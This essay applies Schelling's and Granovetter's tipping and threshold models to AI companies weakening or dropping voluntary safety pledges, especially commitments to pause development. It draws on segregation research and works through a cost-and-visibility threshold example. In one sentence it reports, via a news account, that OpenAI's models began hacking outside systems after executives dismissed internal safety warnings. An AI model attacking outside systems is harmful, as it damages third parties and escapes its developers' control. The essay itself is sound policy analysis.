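# Schelling's tipping model and the collapse of voluntary safety pledges among AI developers

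## What AI developers have promised, and what counts as breaking a promise

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the day. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, guard the models against theft and, in some cases, stop training or releasing a model that they cannot make safe enough. Such a promise is a pledge if no law required the company to make it.

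The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies with a panel of seven outside experts, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Some of them had made the pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute is not neutral. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) noted that it has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share the worry. But readers can check the reported changes by comparing the old pledges with the new ones.

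The reviewer's remark amounts to a causal claim. Can one developer's retreat from a safety pledge lead the others to abandon theirs? If so, does the economist Thomas Schelling's tipping model correctly explain how?

Schelling developed the model around 1970 to explain how a neighbourhood's racial make-up can change quickly and almost completely, even when few residents want to live on a segregated street. Each household moves out when the share of neighbours of another race exceeds its own limit. Each departure changes the mix for everyone who stays and may push another household past its limit. For pledges, the limit becomes a threshold, the share of a developer's peers that must drop a pledge before that developer does too. One company's retreat changes nothing if the thresholds are far apart, but if they are close together, each retreat brings the next developer to its threshold, and a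 practice that looked stable can collapse in a cascade. The tipping point is the share of defectors beyond which the process sustains itself.

Two other explanations compete with tipping. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written by the forecaster and policy writer Wildeford during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma. In its textbook form, each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, though all would do better if nobody cheated. A developer in that position has reason to break its pledge even if no rival has done so. The same is true under the second explanation, in which an outside event, such as a change of government, makes the pledge unattractive to every company at once. In a tipping process, getting the first developer to keep its pledge can lead all the others to keep theirs, while under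 the two rival explanations it preserves only that developer's pledge.

### The pledges and who signed them

The White House commitments of July 2023 came first. Seven companies, listed in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), made eight promises, including promises to let testers attack a model before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to report what each model can and cannot do. The official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), applied the promises about particular models only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

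In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document specifying which safeguards different model capabilities require, before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined a few days before that summit opened in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

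The frameworks are the most detailed pledges. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They began as voluntary, though California, for one, now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which six companies accepted internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's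 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Pledge | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai); from February 2025 also 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
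| Companies' own safety frameworks | From September 2023 (METR's count of December 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

Four of the seven companies at the White House in 2023 also signed both the Seoul commitments and the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute lists the same four as having weakened their pause pledges (Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory). The overlap is weaker evidence against these companies than it looks, because a company can remove a pause from its framework only if it has written one in. Four of the nine companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, have published no framework.

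### If-then commitments, and why a pause is the expensive part

Safety frameworks rely largely on if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

For example, OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, in the version METR excerpted in December 2025, defines a capability level called "High". A model reaches it if it can give novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for this ability, and the rule does not block the release of a model that falls short of the level. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI must have suitable security controls while development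 continues. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Such a rule places fairly little burden on a developer unless the model crosses the line before the safeguards work. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing the model in that case. The Seoul signatories all accepted a general version of this promise. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

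Fewer companies carried the promise into their own frameworks than carried over the easier parts. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained measures for safer deployment and some provision for accountability. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR read.)

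Publishing test results takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment, both of which a developer can estimate in advance. A pause has no fixed length, because nobody knows how long a missing safeguard will take to build, or whether anyone can build it. The developer would also have to pause just after training an unusually capable, and therefore unusually valuable, model. During the pause, it forgoes income from the model while still paying for the researchers and computers behind it.

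The larger difference is that a pause is harder to keep when rivals don't pause too. A report takes about as much work to write whether or not competitors write one. A developer could bear a pause that everyone joined, but pausing alone may be ruinous because, in Wildeford's account, developers that ignore safety while others maintain it can move faster and take market share or a technological lead. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support in 2026 for the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. This dependence on rivals makes the pause commitment the natural place to look for tipping. Promises to publish reports could erode too, but there is less reason to expect one company's lapse to lead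 to another's.

### Three ways to defect

Defection here covers three kinds of conduct, and outsiders can see some of them far better than others.

Open withdrawal is the clearest way to break a promise. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military project, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it removed that commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The removal was public and easy to date, but Google's conduct may have changed earlier. Wildeford points to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021, as a sign that Google was already turning back towards national security work while the pledge still stood. The episode also supports his complaint that companies can abandon voluntary commitments whenever they like with minimal immediate repercussions.

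A developer can also keep the document and weaken the text. Outsiders can compare the versions, but they need judgment to interpret the changes. The Future of Life Institute counts it as progress that Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the company's internal use of its own models. But the institute also finds that the company has in effect voided the pause commitments of earlier versions. Whether the framework as a whole got weaker depends on how much importance the reader gives to a pause. Careful readers can even disagree about what a text contains. METR listed xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, while the institute, half a year later, found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

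The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. A developer can therefore defect from its own framework, in the sense used here, and still argue that it has kept the promise it made in Seoul.

A developer can also break a promise without changing its text, and outsiders can occasionally tell because something is missing. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai under its earlier name, so both had to publish a framework by February 2025. The institute found none from either in mid-2026. Six other signatories are also absent from METR's list of December 2025. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced, so a company that trains no such model might argue that it has nothing to report. Mistral instead responded to the index by telling Axios that the institute's approach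 penalises openly released models.

Most breaches would leave no such gap, because mainly the company itself knows whether it tested a model as hard as it promised, or had safeguards running before its own staff began using the model. Protecting model weights, for example, was among the eight promises of 2023, and eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include it. Yet the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on this protection because they rarely disclose the information. The institute also cannot verify company claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Few frameworks state their danger levels in numbers, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership is allowed to overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, so releasing a model against the group's advice need not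 break the company's framework.

The public therefore tends to learn about conduct inside these companies late and through leaks. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

If developers react to one another, as the tipping model assumes, a breach that rivals never discover cannot push them towards their own thresholds. Undiscovered breaches also bias the public record, which counts companies that openly rewrite their pledges as defectors but misses those that leave their pledges unchanged and quietly ignore them.

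### Treating a pledge as kept or dropped

In the simplest version of Schelling's model, each actor either stays or leaves. Real pledges have several parts, and a company can keep some while breaking others. The White House commitments of 2023 had eight parts, the Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs, and METR found nine elements that recur across the frameworks. It is therefore unclear whether a company that keeps seven promises out of eight is a defector. Counting the broken promises does not settle the matter, because they differ so much in weight. A count would treat dropping a pause commitment the same as dropping the 2023 promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which a company could hardly fail to keep.

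From here on, "the pledge" means the pause commitment in a developer's own framework, and a developer either keeps it or defects. It keeps the pledge as long as its published framework commits it to stop when the required safeguards are not ready, whatever its rivals do, and no public evidence shows that it has broken that commitment. It defects if it withdraws the commitment, makes stopping optional or dependent on what rivals do, or breaches the commitment in a way that outsiders can verify.

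The rule is crude because it treats a small loosening like a full repeal, ignores improvements elsewhere in the same document, and misses hidden breaches. It also leaves out companies such as Mistral and Z.ai, which accepted the general promise in Seoul but never wrote a framework of their own. But it identifies events with dates, which are needed to work out who moved first and who followed. If the Future of Life Institute has read the texts correctly, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all defected under this rule by July 2026.

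## Schelling's tipping model and the arithmetic of thresholds

If we treat a pledge as either kept or dropped, developers are in the same position as Schelling's householders, who either stay in a neighbourhood or leave it. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) presents two models of how such choices add up, and the less famous one suits pledges.

In Schelling's famous checkerboard model, two kinds of counter are scattered over a board, and each counter needs a minimum number or share of its own kind nearby. Counters that fall short move to squares that meet their requirement. Mild requirements can produce strong clustering. In one run, the members of a small minority needed only two others like themselves among the 24 squares around them, yet almost three-quarters of their immediate neighbours ended up being of their own kind. Each counter has its own neighbourhood, centred on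 its square, and all counters of one kind have the same requirement. The results depend on which counters are near each other, and frontier developers have no comparable spatial arrangement.

### A neighbourhood with a boundary

The bounded-neighbourhood model has a single area with a known edge. Everyone would like to live there and cares only about the ratio of black to white residents inside it. Schelling remarked that "residence" could also mean membership of a club, a church or a university, so the model carries over to a group of companies that share a pledge.

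In the model, residents leave when the ratio passes their own limit, the least tolerant first, and outsiders enter when the ratio suits them. Everybody knows the current mix, but nobody tries to predict how it will change.

Schelling's first example has 100 white people whose limits are evenly spread. The most tolerant accepts two black residents for every white one, the median accepts equal numbers, and the least tolerant accepts no black residents. If B black and W white residents live in the area, the number of whites willing to stay is 100 × (1 − B/(2W)). For simplicity, suppose that all 100 whites live there at first and that black residents never leave once they move in.

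With 40 black residents, the ratio of black to white residents is 0.4, and the 20 least tolerant whites leave. Their departure raises the ratio to 40/80, or 0.5, so five more leave. A few more follow, and the white population settles at about 72. With 55 black residents, the number of whites falls from 100 to 72, then to 62, 56, 51, 46, 40, 31, 11 and finally zero. Even the most tolerant white resident, who would have accepted a two-to-one black majority, leaves. About halfway through, departures slow to about five per round, and an observer might well conclude that the exodus was ending, but they then speed up again. The dividing line between the two outcomes is 50 black residents.

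In Schelling's own version, both groups come and go, and mixtures are harder to sustain. With 50 black people whose limits follow the same pattern, 25 white and 25 black people could live together contentedly. But such a mixture attracts newcomers until one group outnumbers the other, the smaller group starts to leave, and the area ends up all white or all black. A mixture can last if people are tolerant enough. If each group has 100 people and its most tolerant member accepts being outnumbered five to one, a mixture of 80 and 80 is stable. All-white and all-black neighbourhoods are also stable, and more than 25% of the other group would have to move in together to shift either one to the stable mixture.

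Schelling found that the same curves describe people who prefer a mixed neighbourhood but would leave if their own group became too small a minority.

Schelling broadened the idea in his 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applications including attendance at faculty seminars, jaywalking, applause, bank runs and political revolutions. In all of these, how attractive it is to do something depends on how many others do it. The book's main finding was that the same set of people can have more than one stable outcome.

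### Where the share of defectors stops changing

The general form needs only one curve. Let F(x) be the share of actors whose threshold is at or below x. If a share r(t) has defected by period t, then everyone with a threshold at or below r(t) has reason to defect in the next period, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) described the process this way, taking the idea of a threshold from Schelling and using riots as the running example. If 60% of a crowd has joined a riot, the share rioting a moment later is the share whose thresholds are 60% or less.

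The share of actors who have defected, r, stops changing when F(r) = r. On a graph, this happens where the curve F meets the diagonal. When the curve is above the diagonal, more actors are ready to defect than have done so, and the share rises. When it is below, some defectors would prefer to return to their pledges, and the share falls if they can.

Only some resting points survive a disturbance. If the share is a small distance e from a resting point r*, then one period later the distance is roughly F′(r*) × e, where F′(r*) is the slope of the curve at that point. With a slope of 0.5, a disturbance of four percentage points shrinks to two and then to one. With a slope of 2, it grows to eight and then to sixteen. The diagonal has a slope of 1, so a resting point is stable if the curve is flatter than the diagonal there, and unstable if the curve is steeper and crosses the diagonal from below.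 An unstable crossing is a tipping point. The slope measures how densely thresholds cluster around that share, and so how many further defections one more defection sets off.

Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, gives an example in which preferences follow a bell-shaped distribution. White residents on average want a neighbourhood at least 75% white, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the average white resident leaves once whites have given up 25% of the homes. The share of homes that whites have left has three resting points, at about 1%, 14% and 100%. If it starts at 10%, it drops to 7% in the next period, then to 3%, and settles near 1%. If it starts at 20%, it rises to 31%, 72% and then 100%. The neighbourhood becomes almost entirely white or entirely non-white, though the average white resident would have accepted one non-white neighbour in four.

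### Two crowds that differ by one person

Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

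If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody will join after seeing just one rioter, and the riot ends there. This change raises the crowd's average threshold by one hundredth. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals rioting in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

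The example is extreme because the chain has a hundred links and each depends on exactly one person. Granovetter showed how fragile it is by imagining crowds of 100 that gather at random in a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% contain exactly one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half of the crowds therefore produce no rioters or only one, though all come from the same population. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such accidents. A gap in the chain stops a riot only if nobody ever acts slightly ahead of their threshold, so real cascades are probably less fragile than the original example.

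Granovetter's second example is harder to dismiss, because its thresholds follow an ordinary bell curve. The average threshold is 25 in a crowd of 100, and only the spread changes. As the spread widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The table applies the formula to four spreads, treating thresholds below zero as zero. The second row corresponds to Easterly's neighbourhood.

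| Average threshold | Standard deviation | Rioters, if nobody is rioting at the start | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | fewer than 1 | about 18 |
| 25 | 10 | about 1 | about 14 |
| 25 | 12 | about 4 | about 9 |
| 25 | 12.5 | nearly 100 | none |

As the spread of thresholds widens, the lower resting point rises and the tipping point falls, until they meet and both disappear. A group can therefore collapse in two ways. An accident or a deliberate push can carry the share of defectors past the tipping point while everyone's thresholds stay the same. Or the thresholds can shift slightly until the lower resting point no longer exists, and the group collapses without any push. Putting the thresholds back doesn't reverse a collapse of the second kind. If the standard deviation returns from 12.5 to 12 after everyone has joined, the number of rioters must still fall below nine before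 the riot dies out by itself. Undoing a collapse therefore takes a larger push than would have prevented it, a property called hysteresis.

A practice can collapse abruptly without a large cause. Between the last two rows of the table, the share of people willing to riot alone rises only from 1.9% to 2.3%, and Granovetter noted that no one would blame so small a change. If several companies drop a pledge within a few months, the speed alone is not evidence that something dramatic happened to all of them.

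Average attitudes also don't predict the outcome. All four crowds in the table have the same average. The history of the term "tipping point" illustrates the mistake of relying on averages. According to The New Republic's *Situationism*, the sociologist Morton Grodzins introduced the term in 1957, suggesting that most whites would leave a neighbourhood once the minority share reached a certain level, usually 20%. But Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, an early version of the work, found that nothing important need happen at 20% even if that is the commonly accepted limit. The outcome depends on how many people have limits well below the usual one, and whether their departure raises the minority share enough to reach other people's limits.

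A threshold doesn't measure belief, either. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think breaking the law was right or even particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing once others had started. In the same way, the head of an AI company may sincerely want every developer to keep a pause commitment and still drop it as soon as one rival does. Thresholds alone aren't enough to determine whether anyone is better off after the collapse. That requires a fuller account of what each actor gains and loses, such as Schelling's 1973 model of choices that affect others.

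The approach assumes that people respond to one another. Granovetter uses the sociologist Max Weber's example of a street where everyone opens an umbrella when it starts to rain. A threshold model of the street would be pointless because people are reacting to the rain rather than to one another. The model is also of little use if nearly all thresholds are at 0% or 100%, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford describes, where all of them are at 0%.

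A shared shock may be harder to distinguish from a cascade than the rain example suggests. Granovetter points out that some people on the street probably do look to see whether others have their umbrellas up. Someone whose suit must be dry-cleaned won't wait for many others, so their threshold is low but not necessarily zero. A change of government or a jump in competition could similarly lower every AI developer's threshold but bring only the lowest to zero. The first developers would then defect because of the shock, and the rest because the first had defected, so evidence of a shock doesn't rule out a cascade.

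### Why nobody sees the collapse coming

Forecasting a cascade requires knowing people's thresholds in advance, and people have reasons to hide them. The economist Timur Kuran's explanation of why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone centres on this concealment. Many people who disliked their governments had pretended otherwise, because open dissent was dangerous. Observers could count the protesters, but they couldn't tell how many others would join if the protests grew a little. Until the first protest, a government whose opponents have closely spaced thresholds looks as secure as one whose opponents will never protest.

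Companies have a similar motive to hide their thresholds. A developer that admitted it would drop its pledge after two rivals dropped theirs would lose much of the credit it gets for making the pledge. It may also not know its own threshold, if its leaders have never had to decide.

Hidden actions have a different effect from hidden thresholds. Granovetter discusses villages where women adopt family planning but keep it secret. Even if enough women have adopted it to persuade the others, the others don't act because they don't know. This secrecy holds back a cascade, and undiscovered breaches of a pledge would do the same. If several breaches came to light together, several developers could reach their thresholds at once.

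Researchers can infer thresholds from the order in which people acted. If a company was the third to defect, they can assign it a threshold of two. But Granovetter concedes that the procedure is circular. It fits any sequence, including one in which the companies paid no attention to each other. To be useful, thresholds inferred from one group have to predict what happens in another.

In a 1977 dissertation that Granovetter describes, David Dozier tested the threshold model on data from 23 Korean villages, which gave the month in which each woman first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The model did worse than standard methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. It did far better when they explained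 more, and many of those predictions were almost exactly right. However, some of the characteristics couldn't have been measured before the women made their choices, so the test was easier than a true forecast. Dozier also had hundreds of individual decisions to work with, and the history of AI pledges doesn't provide that many.

### Do real neighbourhoods tip?

Schelling developed his model to explain a pattern that people believed they had seen. One case in his 1971 paper, from a study by A. J. Mayer, is a neighbourhood of about 700 houses where white owners sold a few homes to black families in 1955. The sale of the third house convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later black families had bought 40 houses, and within another two years they made up more than half of the neighbourhood. The case looks like tipping, but the residents seem to have reacted to the mix they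 expected as well as the current one. Schelling acknowledged that the model left out these expectations, and added that people have a reason to leave early only if leaving late has some disadvantage, such as a lower price for the house.

Finding out whether tipping is common takes data from many neighbourhoods. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) looked for it in US census data from 1970 to 2000. For each decade they had 35,000 to 41,000 census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 metropolitan areas. They tested whether the growth of a tract's white population over ten years dropped suddenly once the minority share at the start of the decade passed some level. "Minority" here includes everyone who is not white, as well as white Hispanics.

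Nobody knew where each city's tipping point was. If researchers search data for the biggest break and then measure it in the same data, they will tend to find one even where none exists. Card and colleagues avoided this by using a random two-thirds of each city's tracts to locate a candidate tipping point and the remaining third to test it.

They found clear breaks. The average candidate point rose from a minority share of about 12% in the 1970s to about 14% in the 1990s. White population growth was lower in tracts just above the candidate point than in tracts just below it, by 12% of the tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14% in the 1980s and 7% in the 1990s. Not every city fitted the pattern. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share. The results for the 1990s were weaker overall, and in one version of the analysis the drop was too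 small to distinguish from zero.

Two further results support the idea that white residents' preferences were behind the breaks. Card and colleagues built an index of racial attitudes from survey answers and found higher tipping points in cities where whites were more tolerant. The gap in attitudes between Memphis and San Diego corresponded to a difference of about 7.5 percentage points in the tipping point. The breaks also occurred in areas that were not close to existing minority neighbourhoods, which would not have happened if those neighbourhoods were just expanding outwards.

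Easterly used the same census database and reached the opposite conclusion. Easterly estimated the whole curve relating the white share of about 41,000 tracts in 1970 to the change in that share by 2000, rather than looking for a break at one point. If Schelling's model is right, tracts above the tipping point should stay white or become whiter, and tracts below it should lose their white residents. The estimated curve had no such point. The white share fell in mostly white tracts, however high it had started, and fell more there than in mixed tracts. When Easterly let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

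In nearly 10% of the tracts, the white share fell by 50 percentage points or more over the thirty years. Easterly attributes the general pattern mainly to white families moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs, and finds that population density strongly predicted the change. He acknowledges that tipping may better describe the decades before 1970.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as tipping. In the version Easterly tested, the tipping point is an unstable crossing, and neighbourhoods move away from it in both directions. Card and colleagues use the term for the point where the stable mixed resting point disappears, as in the last step of the table above. In their model, a neighbourhood below that point can stay mixed for a long time, and its minority share can rise gradually as more minority families look for homes. A falling white share in mostly white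 tracts counts against the two-directional version but not against Card and colleagues' model, particularly in a period when the non-white population of these areas nearly tripled.

The methods differ too. Easterly's smooth curve kept the same shape in every city and could only move up or down, so it would tend to blur breaks that occurred at a minority share of 5% in one city and 20% in another. The choice of measure also matters, because Card and colleagues found that much of the change at the tipping point consisted of white families no longer moving into new housing, rather than minority families replacing them. This change shows up more strongly in the count of white residents (a break of about 7 percentage points in the 1990s) than in their share of the population (about 3 points).

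On balance, the evidence for sudden breaks in white population growth is good, but the evidence that neighbourhoods then lose all their white residents is much weaker. A drop of 12 percentage points over ten years is large, but far from the complete departure in Schelling's example. Easterly notes that the classic story requires an unstable point, but that the existence of one does not prove the story. Even proof of tipping would not explain how American segregation began. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, and said that individual choice might rank only third in importance behind them. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of segregation in America.

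Easterly also shows that a neighbourhood can have tipping points without a general collapse. Suppose a third of white residents will stay only if the neighbourhood is at least 30% white, a third only if it is at least 60% white, and a third only if it is at least 90% white. The curve then has three tipping points with stable mixtures between them, and passing one tipping point takes the neighbourhood only as far as the next stable mixture. The classic collapse requires people with fairly similar thresholds. If developers' thresholds fell into separate groups like these, their pledges could collapse in stages, and each stage would need a new push.

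## Cost and public visibility as the source of a developer's threshold

Residents in Schelling's model leave because of who their neighbours are. Frontier developers have no such feelings about one another, and Google would not weaken a pledge because it was uncomfortable being in a minority of companies that still had one. If tipping depended on wanting similar neighbours, Schelling's threshold arithmetic would not apply to developers.

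Two years after the neighbourhood paper, Schelling dropped the assumption that people wish to be among others like themselves. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he studied any either-or choice whose value to each person depends on how many others make it. With daylight saving, life is easiest when everyone keeps the same time and hardest when half the population is on each, because shops, deliveries and dinner invitations then follow two timetables. Someone on daylight saving would rather have everyone else on standard time than have half of them join in. Nobody in this example cares about being like other people, yet it is stable for everyone to be on daylight saving or for everyone to be on standard time, and if a large enough group switches, the rest can follow. Carrying a visible weapon can work the same way. People who would go unarmed among unarmed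 neighbours may want a weapon for protection once most of the others have one.

These choices are what economists call strategic complements, meaning they become more attractive the more others make them. Tipping requires this reinforcement, but the reason for it doesn't matter.

Schelling mostly assumed that everyone had the same payoffs, but he also worked out what happens when payoffs differ. Adding up the points at which each person would switch gives the same kind of threshold curve as for neighbourhoods and riots. Schelling noted that this curve contains less information than the payoffs behind it. It looks the same whether someone switches early because other people's choices affect them strongly or because they lose little by switching.

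### When defecting pays whatever the others do

It is easy to confuse choices that only affect other people with choices that also reinforce one another. Schelling's paper opens with a 1969 Newsweek report, published after the hockey player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

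His remark fits two different situations. He might put on a helmet once most other players had, in which case helmets could spread by tipping. Or he might prefer to play bareheaded even if everyone else wore a helmet, because he thought he played better that way, and then only a rule would make him wear one. He would welcome the rule in both cases. Developers that say they would pause if their rivals did could also be in either situation. A company can sincerely prefer a world where everyone pauses to one where nobody does, and still gain by carrying on while the others stop.

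The player who always prefers to go bareheaded is in a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. As in the two-person version, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Schelling added that everyone has the same payoffs and that each person is better off the more the others cooperate. He also added that cooperators do better than if everybody had defected only if there are at least k of them, where k is some number greater than one, and that defectors do better still.

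Suppose, for example, that there are ten developers, and that each one that keeps a pledge lowers its own payoff by 3 but raises every other developer's by 1, perhaps by making an accident that discredits the whole industry less likely. A developer is then better off by 3 if it defects, whatever the others do. But if five developers keep the pledge, each gains 4 from the other four and loses 3, so all five are better off than if nobody had kept it. Four would only break even, so k, the smallest number of developers that can benefit by keeping the pledge together, is five. The group of five is fragile, because a member that leaves gets 4 instead of a net 1, and the remaining four then only break even.

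A group in a prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point, because nobody in it is waiting for others to defect first. Its members need an enforceable agreement to escape the worse outcome. When choices reinforce one another, people stuck in the worse outcome need only be confident that enough others will switch, and once everyone has switched, nobody wants to go back.

Schelling also asked how k depends on the number of people outside the group. Shipowners who pay for a lighthouse break even once enough of them share the bill, no matter how many others use the light for free. Whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough other ships hunt without limit. A pause in AI development seems closer to the whaling case, since a few unrestrained developers could build the model the others had held back. Sharing methods for testing models is more like the lighthouse, because the companies that pay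 for the methods benefit from them even if others contribute nothing.

### Deriving a threshold

Developers are probably not all in a prisoner's dilemma, because breaking a public promise itself harms a company, and it would harm some companies more than others. The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let x be the share of a developer's peers that have defected. Keeping the pledge costs the developer

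c + Lx.

Here c is what the pledge costs even if every rival keeps it too, for example in testing and delay, and L is the further loss of business if every rival has defected. Breaking the pledge openly costs

v(1 − x) + p.

The variable v is visibility, or how closely the public, customers, staff and officials watch a developer, and so how much an open breach harms it. The factor (1 − x) represents safety in numbers, which Schelling illustrated with the owner of a double-parked car. Blame shrinks as more companies drop the pledge, from full blame for the first to almost none for the last. The term p is any legal penalty, which is zero for a purely voluntary pledge.

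The developer defects when keeping the pledge costs more than breaking it, so when c + Lx > v(1 − x) + p. Collecting the terms in x gives (L + v)x > v + p − c, and therefore

x > (v + p − c)/(L + v).

A developer's threshold is the number of rivals that must break a safety pledge before it breaks the pledge too. Each defection makes the pledge more expensive for the remaining developers to keep and reduces the embarrassment of breaking it, so further defections become more likely. This can happen even if no developer wants to resemble the others.

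The table applies the formula to six developers that face no legal penalty. L + v is 10 for each developer to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Developer | Visibility (v) | Fixed cost of keeping (c) | Loss to rivals (L) | Threshold | Share of its five peers already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
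| E | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| F | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A defects before any of its peers, because keeping the pledge costs it 3 and a breach would cost only 2. One of B's five peers has now defected. That share, 0.2, is above B's threshold of 0.1, so B defects too, which brings C past its threshold, and so on down the table. Even F eventually defects. Its pledge costs it nothing as long as its rivals keep theirs, and it began with the most to lose from a breach, but once the other five have defected, nobody would single it out for doing the same.

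Now suppose B's fixed cost falls from 3 to 1, perhaps because a shared testing service does some of the work. B's threshold rises to 0.3. A still defects, but the share of defectors among the other five companies is then only 0.2, which is too low to move B, or C, whose threshold is also 0.3. The collapse stops at A, so cutting one company's cost by 2 preserves five pledges. But if any of those five companies defected for its own reasons, the share of defectors would reach 0.4 for the others and the collapse would resume.

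B and C now have the same threshold for different reasons. B's pledge costs less to keep, while C would suffer more from an open breach. This is the loss of information that Schelling described. An observer can't tell from the order in which companies defect whether low cost or visibility was holding them back.

In this formula, competition alone never makes a developer the first to break its pledge. When no rival has defected, Lx is zero, so a developer defects first only if the fixed cost of keeping its pledge exceeds the cost of breaking it. Once a rival has defected, a developer under heavy competitive pressure may follow very quickly. More public visibility raises a developer's threshold, but once every rival has defected, breaking the pledge costs nothing. Without a legal penalty, the developer will then break any pledge that costs something to keep.

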